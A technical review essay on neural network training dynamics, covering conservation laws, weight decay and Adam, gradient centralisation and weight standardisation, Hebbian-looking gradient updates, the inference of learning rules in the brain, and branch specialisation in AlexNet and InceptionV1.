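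For example, if a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first class is correct, the error signals are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. If an input has an activity of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the three weights leaving it change by 0.05, −0.03 and −0.02, which add up to zero. Subtractive normalisation imposes the same kind of limit, but on the weights entering a unit rather than those leaving an input. In the two-eye model, a limit on outgoing weights makes cells compete for an eye instead of making the eyes compete for a cell.

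Batch normalisation gives the second conserved quantity. It shifts and rescales each unit's summed input to have mean zero and variance 1 across a batch of examples. Doubling all the weights into the unit, along with its bias (a constant added to the sum), therefore leaves the normalised input unchanged. As a result, the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector, so training can turn the vector but conserves its sum of squared weights. This limit does apply to the weights into a single unit, and it matches the version of multiplicative normalisation that fixes the sum of squares.

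The third law concerns hidden ReLU units. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. Training therefore conserves the difference between the sum of its squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If these sums start at 1 and 0.25, the difference stays at 0.75, so when the outgoing sum reaches 1, the incoming sum is 1.75. This law makes the two sets of weights grow together but doesn't limit the size of either. In the two-layer linear network, the weights p and q stayed equal for the same reason. The single-cell Hebbian model has no such law because it has no outgoing weights that learn.

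In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) show that, for the basic cases, no further law fixes the total weight into an ordinary hidden unit. Training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs conserves only these differences and quantities calculated from them. In an attention layer, one pair of weight matrices determines which words the layer reads from, and another pair determines what it takes from them. Training conserves a difference within each pair, which again limits neither matrix on its own. For attention layers, the proof that there are no other laws covers only those with a single head (one set of these matrices). With several heads, training conserves the same differences for each head, but whether it conserves anything else is an open question.

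Marcotte and colleagues also show that adding a residual connection around a block of layers doesn't change the block's own conservation laws. In residual image networks, they found no law that involves only the weights one block uses to write to the residual stream and the weights the next block uses to read from it. Neighbouring blocks therefore don't share a fixed total of these weights.

### Weight decay, finite steps and Adam

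The laws hold exactly only in idealised training, with infinitely small steps and no weight decay, and real training breaks each law in a different way.

Finite steps don't affect the softmax sum, because the changes in every step add up to zero. Weight decay does, because it shrinks every weight. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (Miyagawa, 2022) describes a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01. The theory predicts that the sum shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.0010005 per step, and the measured rate agreed to all those digits. At that rate, about 37 per cent of the sum is left after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 10,000. Subtractive normalisation would keep the sum at its starting value.

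The batch-normalised weight vector is sensitive to step size as well. A step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer: if the vector has length 1 and the step has length 0.1, the new length is √1.01, or about 1.005. Weight decay pulls the other way. Kunin and colleagues combine the two effects in an equation for the squared length, r²:

d(r²)/dt = −2λr² + η|g|²

Here λ is the decay coefficient and g is the gradient for these weights. The gradient gets smaller as the vector gets longer, because the same step turns a long vector less. If c is the size of the gradient when the vector has length 1, then |g| = c/r, and the two effects balance when

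r⁴ = ηc²/2λ.

The length therefore settles, provided that c does, because growth and decay balance, not because of the conservation law. Oja's rule has a similar balance, but its weight vector always settles at length 1, while this length depends on the learning rate, the decay and the size of the gradients. The direction keeps changing, whereas the weight vector of a Hebbian cell with multiplicative normalisation comes to rest on an eigenvector. According to Miyagawa, the gradient-trained vector turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, or roughly a quarter of a degree with a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.0001.

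Kunin and colleagues tested their corrected equations on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and the predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly for all three quantities. With very strong momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the softmax sum oscillated as it decayed. Marcotte and colleagues show that during gradient descent on small batches, a conserved quantity drifts by at most an amount proportional to the number of steps times the square of the step size, as long as the gradients stay bounded. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps therefore halves the possible drift.

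Adam disrupts conservation more because it scales each weight's step separately, so changes that would have added up to zero no longer do. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. In their calculations, two-layer linear networks and attention layers trained this way had no conserved quantities, except for the trivial network with one input, one hidden unit and one output.

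Language models, for example, end in a softmax over their whole vocabulary. The weights that produce a word's score form its output embedding, and the softmax law implies that the average of all the output embeddings stays where it started. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that Adam shifts this average because it scales up the steps for rare words. They trained models with 125 million parameters on 20 billion words and word fragments. With Adam, the average embedding ended up 82 per cent as long as a typical embedding. It was only 2 per cent as long when they trained the embeddings by gradient descent with momentum, and 3 per cent with a modified Adam that applied the same scaling to every word.

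In larger models the modified version still allowed drift of up to 14 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for ordinary Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this is because the models used the same table of embeddings for their inputs and outputs. The softmax law does not cover the part of each update that comes from the input side.

### A unit that reads a mean-centred input

The closest match to subtractive normalisation comes from what happens to a unit's inputs. Many transformers use layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which takes a vector of activities, subtracts the average of its entries from each of them, and divides the results by their standard deviation. The entries of the new vector, x̂, add up to zero. A unit that reads it has the update

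Δw = ηδx̂,

and since the entries of x̂ add up to zero, so do the weight changes. The unit's total incoming weight stays fixed whatever the task and whatever the value of δ.

Take the raw activities (2.2, 0.8, 0), whose average is 1. Leaving out the division, x̂ is (1.2, −0.2, −1.0). If ηδ is 0.1, the weights change by 0.12, −0.02 and −0.10. A unit with the same δ that read the raw activities would change its weights by 0.22, 0.08 and 0, and subtracting the average of those changes, 0.10, gives the same three numbers. If P is the projection that removes the average, then

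P(ηδx) = ηδ(Px).

For a given error signal, centring the input has the same effect on the weights as normalising the update by subtraction.

A Hebbian unit gives almost the same match. Its inputs are now Px, so their correlation matrix is PCP and the averaged rule becomes dw/dt = PCPw. This is subtractive normalisation without the constant push towards the best-correlated inputs. That push is zero in the two-eye cell, so the weights would follow the same path as before, from (0.55, 0.45) to (1, 0).

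In a real transformer, the total of a unit's incoming weights is not conserved, for several reasons. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient, so with a step size of 0.1 the changes in the example become 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and the total falls by 0.1. LayerNorm also multiplies each entry of x̂ by a learned gain and adds a learned bias, so the entries may no longer add up to zero. With a gain of 2 on the middle entry, the unit's input is (1.2, −0.4, −1.0), and the total changes by −0.02 even under plain gradient descent. Weight decay also shrinks the total.

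Many language models use RMSNorm, which takes less computation than LayerNorm because it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting the mean. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) compared seven models. The older ones, including GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and two Pythia models, use LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm. The exact law therefore doesn't apply to the Llama models under any optimiser.

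An approximate version of this constraint might hold. When Gupta and colleagues ran a million words and word-fragments from Wikipedia through these models, the activity vectors' entries averaged close to zero, even in the models with RMSNorm. They conclude that LayerNorm's subtraction is redundant once a model has finished training. But the total weight stays fixed only if each vector's entries add up to zero or the errors cancel. An average close to zero over many words does not ensure either, because δ varies from word to word.

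### Totals that do not affect the output

Even where these laws hold exactly, there is a serious objection to treating them as normalisation. In the Hebbian model, a larger total weight would give a larger response, and only the limit stops the total from growing. In gradient training, by contrast, a conserved sum stays constant because changing it would not affect the output. Training doesn't push the sum upwards, so holding it fixed doesn't deprive any input of weight it would otherwise have gained.

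With a mean-centred input, for instance, a unit with weights of (0.55, 0.45) gives the same output as one with weights of (5.55, 5.45), because the extra 5 multiplies entries that add up to zero. In the two-eye cell, centring turns the inputs into ½(x_L − x_R) and ½(x_R − x_L). When Hebbian learning has taken the weights to (1, 0), the cell's output is ½(x_L − x_R). It responds as strongly to the right eye as to the left, with the opposite sign, even though its weights make it look monocular. Weights of (0.5, −0.5) would give the same response.

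This effect is much weaker in a language model, where the vector has thousands of entries and no single entry changes the average much. A unit with one large weight would then respond mainly to the input with that weight, though its total weight would still have no effect on its output.

The classes in a softmax compete because their probabilities must add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. This competition would be the same whether an input's outgoing weights added up to 0 or to 100.

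With batch normalisation, the conserved quantity affects how fast a unit learns. In *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, Tanaka and Kunin (2021) trained two copies of an image classifier, one with its initial weights rescaled. Both copies began with the same loss because the rescaling didn't alter their outputs, but their losses then followed different courses. A longer weight vector turns less with each step, so its length acts like a learning-rate setting rather than a total that the inputs must share.

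### Gradient centralisation

A fixed total can also affect the output if engineers impose it directly. *Gradient Centralization* (Yong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the average from the gradient for each unit's incoming weights at the start of each step. This applies the projection P to the gradient, so plain gradient descent keeps each unit's total incoming weight at its starting value. The unit still receives its raw inputs, so the total affects its response. Adding the same amount to every input changes the summed input by that amount times the starting total. Gradient centralization is the closest method in deep networks to subtractive normalisation, and its formula differs only in having δ in place of y.

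That difference changes the outcome. For a linear unit with a target, the averaged rule is

dw/dt = P(b − Cw),

where b again lists the average product of the target and each input. Suppose the two-eye cell starts at (0.55, 0.45) and its target is the sum of the two eyes' signals. Plain gradient descent would take the weights to (1, 1), but centralisation holds their total at 1. The limit now has a real effect, since neither eye can have the weight that the task calls for. The cell settles at (0.5, 0.5), with the two eyes sharing the shortage equally. Subtractive normalisation with the Hebbian rule would have given one eye everything, because that rule enlarges any difference between the weights. The gradient rule shrinks a difference that the target doesn't require.

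If the target is the left eye's signal alone, the cell's weights go to (1, 0), as they would without centralisation. That depends on the weights starting with a total of 1, but in practice starting totals are close to zero. Yong and colleagues found that the average incoming weight in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, was tiny both in a randomly initialised network and in one already trained in the usual way. If the two-eye cell's weights start with a total of zero, the left-eye target takes them to (0.5, −0.5), so the right eye keeps a connection as strong as the left's but negative.

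Centralisation improved accuracy modestly in nearly every test. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network from 76.9 to 78.8 per cent and that of a 121-layer network from 79.3 to 79.7 per cent. On ImageNet, it cut ResNet-50's error from 23.7 to 23.2 per cent. When Yong and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network to distinguish types of aircraft, car, dog and bird, centralisation raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

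"Gradient Centralization" explains the gains from subtracting the average gradient without referring to competition between weights. Removing the average makes the gradients smaller and the loss smoother, which steadies training. It also fixes the total of each unit's incoming weights, which restricts the weights the network can choose and so reduces overfitting. The paper doesn't measure whether units came to rely on fewer inputs. Its results with Adam suggest that keeping the total exactly fixed isn't essential. Centralisation raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.6 to 72.8 per cent with Adam, even though Adam rescales each weight's gradient after the average has been removed, so the totals should drift.

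Later optimisers have used the method for similar reasons. *Ranger21* (2021) includes it in a package of training techniques and reports faster, smoother training. *GCSAM* (2025) combines it with a search for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

### Weight standardisation

*Micro-Batch Training with Batch-Channel Normalization and Weight Standardization* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes another method, which acts on the weights themselves. The network stores a set of weights for each unit. Each time it runs, it subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation and uses the result. The weights it uses therefore always add up to zero, and the sum of their squares never changes. This combines a subtractive limit with a multiplicative one.

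Qiao and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one image at a time on each processor, a setting in which batch normalisation works badly, and used a different method to normalise the activities.

| Treatment of each unit's incoming weights | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 24.81% |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 24.60% |
| Subtract the average | 23.96% |
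| Both | 23.72% |

Subtraction accounts for most of the improvement, and a comparison with two older methods supports this. Weight normalisation, which separates the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction, gave an error of 25.09 per cent, slightly worse than no treatment. A version that also subtracted the average gave 24.23 per cent.

Subtraction helps to keep units in use in a network of ReLUs, so a deep network can benefit from it without the competition that makes cells lose inputs in the Hebbian model of the developing cortex. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit's inputs usually have averages above zero. If its weights have a negative total, the summed input may be below zero for every example. The unit then outputs zero for every example and receives no error signal, so it rarely recovers. If the inputs have similar averages and the weights add up to zero, the summed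 input averages about zero, and the unit responds to some examples and not to others. Qiao and colleagues give this as one reason for their results, along with a smoother loss.

### No bounds on individual weights

Fixing the total weight doesn't segregate inputs by itself. In Miller and MacKay's theorems, weights end at an upper or lower limit because the model imposes both limits on each weight. Gradient centralisation, weight standardisation and ordinary training impose no such limits.

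If weights can fall below zero, an input that loses weight can stay connected through a negative weight. In the two-eye cell, weights of (3, −2) have the same total as (1, 0) but leave the cell strongly connected to both eyes. Under the Hebbian rule with subtractive normalisation and no bounds, the weights would pass through (1, 0) and (3, −2) and keep growing in magnitude. The weights of a gradient-trained cell instead settle at whatever values suit the task, including intermediate ones.

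Weight standardisation limits how large one weight can get, because it fixes the sum of the squares, but the limit is too loose to act as a ceiling. If a unit has n inputs, its working weights have a root mean square of 1, and the largest weight it can have is √(n − 1). For a unit that reads a 3 × 3 patch from 64 channels, n is 576 and the maximum is about 24. A weight could reach this only if the other 575 were all equal and slightly negative. In the Hebbian model of a 13 × 13 grid, by contrast, 42 inputs could reach the ceiling together.

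The closest thing to saturation in a deep network affects all of a unit's incoming weights at once. When an S-shaped unit's response flattens, its output becomes less sensitive to its summed input, so δ shrinks and every incoming weight changes more slowly. When a ReLU's output is zero, its incoming weights stop changing. In both cases, the unit keeps the mixture of inputs it had at the time, whereas in the Hebbian model each weight stops separately at its own bound and the mixture disappears.

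Gradient centralisation lacks bounds on the weights, but adding them wouldn't necessarily make a unit segregate its inputs. With weights bounded between 0 and 1, the two-eye cell whose target is the sum of both signals would still settle at (0.5, 0.5), and neither weight would ever reach a bound.

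## Why gradient updates can look Hebbian late in training

Weight decay can make gradient updates resemble Hebbian ones, although it doesn't make a unit's inputs compete for a fixed total as subtractive normalisation does. Decay shrinks the weights, so they can keep their size only if the rest of the update enlarges them. Koplow and colleagues showed that this part of the update points, on average, in a Hebbian direction, whatever learning rule produces it.

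### The signal that balances weight decay

Take a layer with weights W, inputs x and summed inputs y = Wx. Each training step changes the weights by

ΔW = η(G − γW),

where γ is the strength of the decay and G is the learning signal, the part of the update that comes from the learning rule. Under gradient descent, G is δxᵀ, the table of products of each unit's error signal with each input. Once the weights have stopped changing on average, the two parts must cancel:

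average of G = γW.

The Hebbian update for the same layer would be yxᵀ. To see whether two tables of weight changes point the same way, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. This total is their inner product, and it is positive if the two tables mostly agree. For the average learning signal and the average Hebbian update, it comes to

γ × average of W·(yxᵀ) = γ × average of y·(Wx) = γ × average of |y|².

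This is positive if the layer responds to at least one input. The derivation doesn't depend on the rule that produces G. The signal could even come from a process that learns nothing, as long as it keeps the weights from decaying to zero.

The two-eye cell from earlier sections shows the size of the effect. Suppose the correlation between the eyes is 0.4, the target is the left eye's signal and γ is 0.2. Gradient descent would take the weights to (1, 0) without decay, but with decay they settle at about (0.81, 0.06). The average learning signal is then 0.2 times the weights, or about (0.16, 0.01), while the Hebbian update would be about (0.84, 0.39). The cosine similarity between the two, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, is 0.94.

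The reason is that decay keeps the cell's output a little weaker than the loss favours, so the error signal tends to have the same sign as the output. Multiplying the balance condition by the weights makes this exact:

average of δ·y = γ|W|²,

where |W|² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient and Hebbian updates therefore tend to agree on individual inputs as well as on average. This further step assumes that all the input vectors have about the same length, as they do after normalisation.

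At exact balance, the strength of the decay hardly affects the angle. If γ is 0.002 instead of 0.2, the cosine is still 0.93. But the average learning signal is about 80 times smaller, so a slight departure from balance can exceed it. A departure of 0.01 in the average signal is only 6 per cent of the balancing signal when γ is 0.2, but five times that signal when γ is 0.002.

Koplow and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. If A is the cosine at exact balance and q is the size of the departure relative to the balancing signal γW, the actual cosine is at least

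(A − q) / (1 + q),

provided that q is less than A. With A at 0.94 and q at 0.5, the cosine is at least 0.29. The updates can therefore look Hebbian while the network is still learning, and stronger decay lets this happen further from balance.

### Alignment in small networks

Koplow and colleagues trained small networks on two kinds of task. In one, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units classified CIFAR-10 images. In the other, a network learned to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", a network of the same design with fixed random weights. They also trained a two-layer transformer on a version of the teacher task. For each batch of examples, they calculated the cosine similarity between the learning signal and the Hebbian update.

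On CIFAR-10, alignment rose with weight decay for all four activation functions tested. One update late in training, from a network with a weight decay of 0.05, had a cosine similarity of 0.93, while another from a network without weight decay had a cosine similarity of 0.05.

The teacher-task experiment compared four learning signals: plain gradient descent (SGD), Adam, direct feedback alignment, and a random signal from which the network could not learn the task. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random weights. The table gives the average alignment over ten runs.

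| Network and learning signal | No decay | γ = 0.00005 | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression network, SGD | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Regression network, Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | Weights fell to zero |
| Regression network, direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Regression network, random signal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer, SGD | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
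| Transformer, Adam | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Weights fell to zero |
| Transformer, direct feedback alignment | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Transformer, random signal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Even a random signal can look Hebbian when the weights decay. A second network with fixed random weights converted each batch of inputs into a table of weight changes. The training procedure then added or subtracted this table, whichever brought the overall length of the weights closer to 100. Without decay, the length settled at 100, and the additions and subtractions cancelled out. With decay, the length kept falling below 100, so most of the updates enlarged the weights, as Hebbian updates do. The regression network reached an alignment of 0.50 without learning anything about its task, while the transformer reached only 0.09.

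The trend also appeared in the second layer of classifiers with up to 50 million parameters. But in larger networks, or with other optimisers, some or all layers became strongly anti-Hebbian even under heavy decay. Koplow and colleagues suspect that these layers had not reached balance, but have no theory of when this happens. Their largest networks are still far smaller than current language models.

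The derivation can't apply with batch normalisation, which keeps the gradient at right angles to each unit's weights, so the average gradient can't equal γW. In the small CIFAR-10 classifier, batch normalisation made the updates slightly anti-Hebbian. Koplow and colleagues also mention that combining it with residual connections can make deeper networks more Hebbian, but this remains unexplained.

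### Noise and anti-Hebbian updates

Random noise in the weights has the opposite effect to weight decay. Suppose a unit's output should be 1, but noise makes it 1.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The error signals are −0.2 and 0.2, so the products of error and output are −0.24 and 0.16, which average −0.04. Because the larger outputs are corrected downward, the learning signal opposes the Hebbian update on average.

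For a linear unit with target z, let u be the output without noise and σ² the variance of the noise on each weight. The average inner product between the gradient and Hebbian updates is

|x|² [u(z − u) − σ²|x|²].

Weight decay makes the first term in the brackets positive by holding the output below its target, while noise makes the second term more negative. The two effects balance when γ is roughly proportional to σ², so doubling the standard deviation of the noise requires about four times as much decay to keep the updates Hebbian.

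Koplow and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every weight at each step of the teacher task. The boundary between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian updates followed the predicted curve. Training on small batches also makes the weights fluctuate, which may explain the slightly negative alignment in the table for training without weight decay. The pattern was harder to reproduce in classification tasks and in much larger networks, where it appeared reliably only in the last few layers.

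The networks with the lowest validation loss, the error on examples held back from training, had an alignment close to zero. Reducing both noise and decay lowered the loss, and it also brings the alignment close to zero, so this result doesn't show that avoiding Hebbian updates helps a network to generalise.

### Alignment without competition

An update can look Hebbian whether or not the unit's inputs have segregated. If the two-eye cell's target is the sum of both eyes' signals and γ is again 0.2, the weights settle at (0.875, 0.875). The average learning signal is (0.175, 0.175) and the Hebbian update would be (1.225, 1.225), so their cosine is exactly 1. This cell is binocular, whereas actual Hebbian growth with subtractive normalisation would have made it monocular. The cell that learned to follow the left eye had a slightly lower cosine, although its weights look much more like those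 of a segregated Hebbian cell.

The result also depends on the learning signal opposing decay. If a subtractive limit replaces decay, as in gradient centralisation, and holds the total weight at 1, the cell settles at (0.5, 0.5) for the same target. The learning signal there is (0.7, 0.7), which again matches the Hebbian direction. But if the total is fixed at 3, the cell settles at (1.5, 1.5), its output is too large, and the learning signal is (−0.7, −0.7), which is exactly anti-Hebbian. The sign under a subtractive limit therefore depends on whether the fixed total is too small or too large for the task.

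The resemblance does not hold in reverse, since the networks that Koplow and colleagues trained with Hebbian rules did not end up with gradient-like updates. The network trained with Oja's rule also classified images poorly. Another rule standardised the weights after every step, which usually includes a subtractive step, so this rule is the closest their experiments come to subtractive normalisation.

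### Weights, activities and error signals

Balance between decay and noise may also shape what a layer represents. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed that three tables become proportional to one another on the output side of a layer:

- the correlations among its outputs, the average of yyᵀ;
- the correlations among their error signals, the average of δδᵀ;
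- the overlaps between its units' weights, WWᵀ.

The same should hold on the input side for the correlations among the inputs, the correlations among the error signals passed back to them, and WᵀW. Each side has three pairs of matrices, which makes six relations in all.

The argument for the output side is based on how yyᵀ changes during a training step. Decay shrinks the outputs in every direction, while the noise in each step expands them in the directions where the error signals vary most. If these effects balance, the outputs vary most in the same directions as the error signals. The proof assumes that input and error vectors have nearly constant lengths, and that both the weights and their overlaps have stopped changing on average. Training on small batches can't fully satisfy the last condition because the individual steps never shrink to zero, so Ziyin and colleagues expect some of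 the relations to fail.

They compared each pair of tables by correlating the entries. In an 18-layer image classifier, the correlations exceeded 0.7 in the last two layers quite early in training and kept rising. In a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, each attention head's activities matched its error signals more closely than activities matched between different heads, or between the same head before and after training. From the third layer on, the variance of the activities was proportional to the variance of the error signals. In the second layer it was roughly proportional to the square of the error signals' variance, and in the first layer to the cube.

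In fully connected networks, stronger decay always improved the match, and later layers generally matched better than earlier ones. The theory predicts that with weak decay, only two of the six relations remain strong: the one between outputs and weights, and the one between weights and the error signals passed back to the inputs.

One of the six relations, in which the input correlations are proportional to WᵀW, looks especially Hebbian. When it holds, the layer's weights are largest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Hebbian growth with a multiplicative limit also aligns weights with the main direction of variation in the inputs. But gradient descent with decay and noise can produce this pattern too, so finding it in a trained network is weaker evidence of Hebbian growth than it would otherwise be.

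The two accounts differ on whether a layer represents variation that doesn't matter to the task. Ziyin and colleagues proved that if a layer's activities and error signals are aligned in this way, its activities don't vary in any direction that leaves the loss unchanged. If lighting varies more than anything else in a set of photographs, a Hebbian layer should represent it regardless of the task, while a late layer of a well-aligned object classifier should not. This test would be less useful in early layers, where the alignment is often poor.

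### Hebbian-looking changes in the brain

A synapse can appear to follow a Hebbian rule because the rule is built into it, or because some other learning process is maintaining its strength against decay. In both brains and deep networks, a correlation between weight changes and the activity at both ends of a connection is consistent with either explanation. This ambiguity removes one argument against gradient learning in the brain, but it is not evidence that the brain uses gradient learning.

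The ambiguity mainly affects changes that researchers observe during ordinary activity. In many experiments on brain slices, they force two connected cells to fire together and then measure the connection. If it strengthens, but not when only one cell fires, joint firing caused the change. An average correlation between error signals and outputs doesn't explain that result, because the experimenter imposed the activity.

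Late in training, units in Koplow and colleagues' networks often swung between strongly Hebbian and strongly anti-Hebbian updates, which cancelled out over time. A short recording from one cell could therefore look consistent with either rule. Their proof also assumes that all synapses on a cell decay at the same rate, though different cells can have different rates. In real neurons, the rate may well differ between synapses on the same cell.

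Some behavioural evidence supports the decay that the explanation requires. In *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024) fitted learning rules to the choices of 18 fruit flies choosing between two odours with different chances of reward. The rules predicted the choices better when the change in a synapse could depend on its current strength, and the fitted effect was negative, so stronger synapses lost more. But the researchers didn't observe the flies' synapses, so the fit can't show directly that they decay.

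### Identifying a learning rule from recordings

Following a network throughout learning might provide other evidence about its learning rule. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues trained 1,056 networks on image and sound tasks using four rules: gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and two methods that send errors back without copying the forward weights. They recorded simple statistics of each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights or activities, and trained classifiers to identify the rule from them.

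The best classifier rarely confused the learning rules, and it still worked well on network designs it hadn't been trained on. It did worse on networks that learned without labels when it had been trained only on networks that learned with them. Activities were more useful than weights when measurements were noisy or covered few units, and recordings spread across all of learning were better than the same number taken close together. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recordings from several hundred cells might be enough to identify a learning rule.

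That suggestion depends on the brain's rule resembling one in the training set. The classifiers were trained on networks with known learning rules, and none used plain Hebbian learning, which fails to train deep networks of this kind. The study shows that different error-driven rules leave different traces, but it doesn't show that a recording could be used to distinguish a Hebbian rule from gradient descent.

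Even a complete record of a cell's activity may not identify its plasticity rule. In *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024) simulated a small linear network that learned by Oja's rule. They then trained a flexible model of plasticity until a second network could not distinguish the activity it produced from the original. Several quite different rules passed this test. The weights converged to the first principal component of the inputs under Oja's rule, but never did under a substitute rule. *eLife* judged the evidence incomplete for rules other than Oja's.

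Mehta and colleagues recovered Oja's rule from simulated activity, even when they used only half the cells. They had made the problem easier by giving their model the correct wiring and a short list of possible terms that included the two in Oja's rule. Ramesh and colleagues also recovered the rule when they narrowed the search. The inferred rule therefore depends partly on which rules a researcher considers. Mehta and colleagues expect unlimited data to leave only one rule, though their own fits did not always give a unique answer.

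Experimenters can better distinguish learning rules by controlling how cells affect behaviour. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, simulated an animal that moves a cursor through a brain-computer interface. The experimenter chooses how each cell moves the cursor, and can therefore calculate how each cell should change to reduce the error. The simulated network learned either by supervised learning, using its own imperfect estimate of each cell's effect, or by reinforcement learning, which tries random variations and keeps those that earn more reward.

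Reinforcement learning follows the true gradient on average, while the faulty estimate biases supervised learning. Portes and colleagues could usually identify the rule from the direction of change in the network's activity. The method failed once the estimate became accurate, because both rules then predicted nearly the same changes. Strong feedback from the cursor could also hide reinforcement learning, and noise confined to a few patterns of activity could hide supervised learning.

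The same arrangement could test for a Hebbian mechanism if an experimenter reversed a cell's effect on the cursor without altering the activity at either end of its synapses. The synaptic changes should then stay the same under a plain Hebbian rule but reverse direction under a gradient rule. The switch also takes the network away from balance, so any resemblance to Hebbian learning that came from weight decay should weaken or disappear. The mouse experiment by Francioni and colleagues came close to this design. It gave neighbouring cells opposite effects on the task, and the cells' dendrites received opposite signals.

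## Separation of features between branches and residual streams

In the visual cortex, inputs from the two eyes compete and end up connected to different cells, which form alternating bands called ocular dominance columns. Some deep networks also divide their features between parallel parts, called branches. Engineers design the branches, but they don't choose which features each one learns.

### Colour and edges in AlexNet

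The best-known example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its first two layers are split into two branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. Its designers split them only so that training could run on two graphics processors. After training, the first layer in one branch contained black-and-white filters that respond to edges at particular angles, while in the other it contained detectors for broad areas of colour.

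Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, report that the same division appears consistently when they retrain AlexNet, though they don't say how many times they did so. The division also appeared in other architectures whose early layers they split in two, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The specialisation was much less clear in AlexNet's later layers, where units formed dozens of small clusters that were hard to distinguish from chance.

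Colour and edges might separate this consistently because of correlations in the photographs, or because recognising things requires different processing for each. The first explanation would resemble the two-eye model, where chance decides which eye a cell keeps, but the inputs always divide by eye because activity is most correlated within each eye. We can't tell from these networks which explanation is right, because they all learned to classify natural photographs, and their inputs and task differed too little.

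The division also exists without branches. Voss and colleagues took the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, ignored their signs, and calculated the main patterns of connection between units. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. When they trained a network with four branches in its first layer, the branches differed in both colour and fineness of detail. It seems that the grouping can form without a barrier between branches, and that branches make it visible.

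### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Most of InceptionV1's later layers have four branches, which differ in the size of the image patch that their filters cover. In the layer called mixed3b, the branch with the largest filters (5 × 5 positions) has 96 of the 480 units, yet Voss and colleagues found all 30 of the layer's curve-related features there. If each feature had an independent one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability of finding all 30 there would be less than one in 10²⁰. In the layer before, mixed3a, the 5 × 5 branch has 32 of the 256 units and contains all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white.

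Voss and colleagues point out that filter size can't fully explain where features form, though large filters may be better for detecting curves, because the two layers contain similar features at the same scale. If size alone decided it, the 5 × 5 branch should specialise in the same thing in both layers, but it specialises in colour in one and curves in the other.

Those counts treat each unit as one feature, which hides features spread over several units. Gorton (2024) looked for these in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a layer's activities from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large set. Gorton first trained the autoencoder on only the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within one branch, but training on the whole layer showed that many features were spread across branches. The most localised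 feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch, while others had almost none there. Curve detectors were still among the most localised features. In a preliminary look at a much later layer, only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined the five layers after mixed3b. From the second of these layers onwards, the 5 × 5 branches mostly represented animals, moving from particular poses and positions to dog breeds. Colour features tended to concentrate in a branch with 1 × 1 filters. But the animal-part features in one layer had only 40 to 60 per cent of their weight in the 5 × 5 branch, and it is unclear how high this share must be to count as specialisation.

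Bozoukov suggests that specialisation in one layer encourages the same specialisation in the matching branch of the next. However, the branches rejoin at the end of every layer, so each branch can read from all the branches before it. Filter size is a simpler explanation for why branches of the same size keep similar features.

### How a small lead can grow

Voss and colleagues propose, as an intuition, that specialisation grows through a feedback loop. The first half of a branch benefits from forming features that the second half can use, and the second half tends to form features that the first half can help to build. A simple linear model shows when such a loop would work.

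Suppose that two branches, A and B, contribute to the same feature, and that the network adds their contributions. Each branch is a chain of L layers with the same weight, b, in every layer, so its strength is a = bᴸ. If the target for their combined strength is 1, gradient descent gives

db/dt = bᴸ⁻¹ (1 − a_A − a_B).

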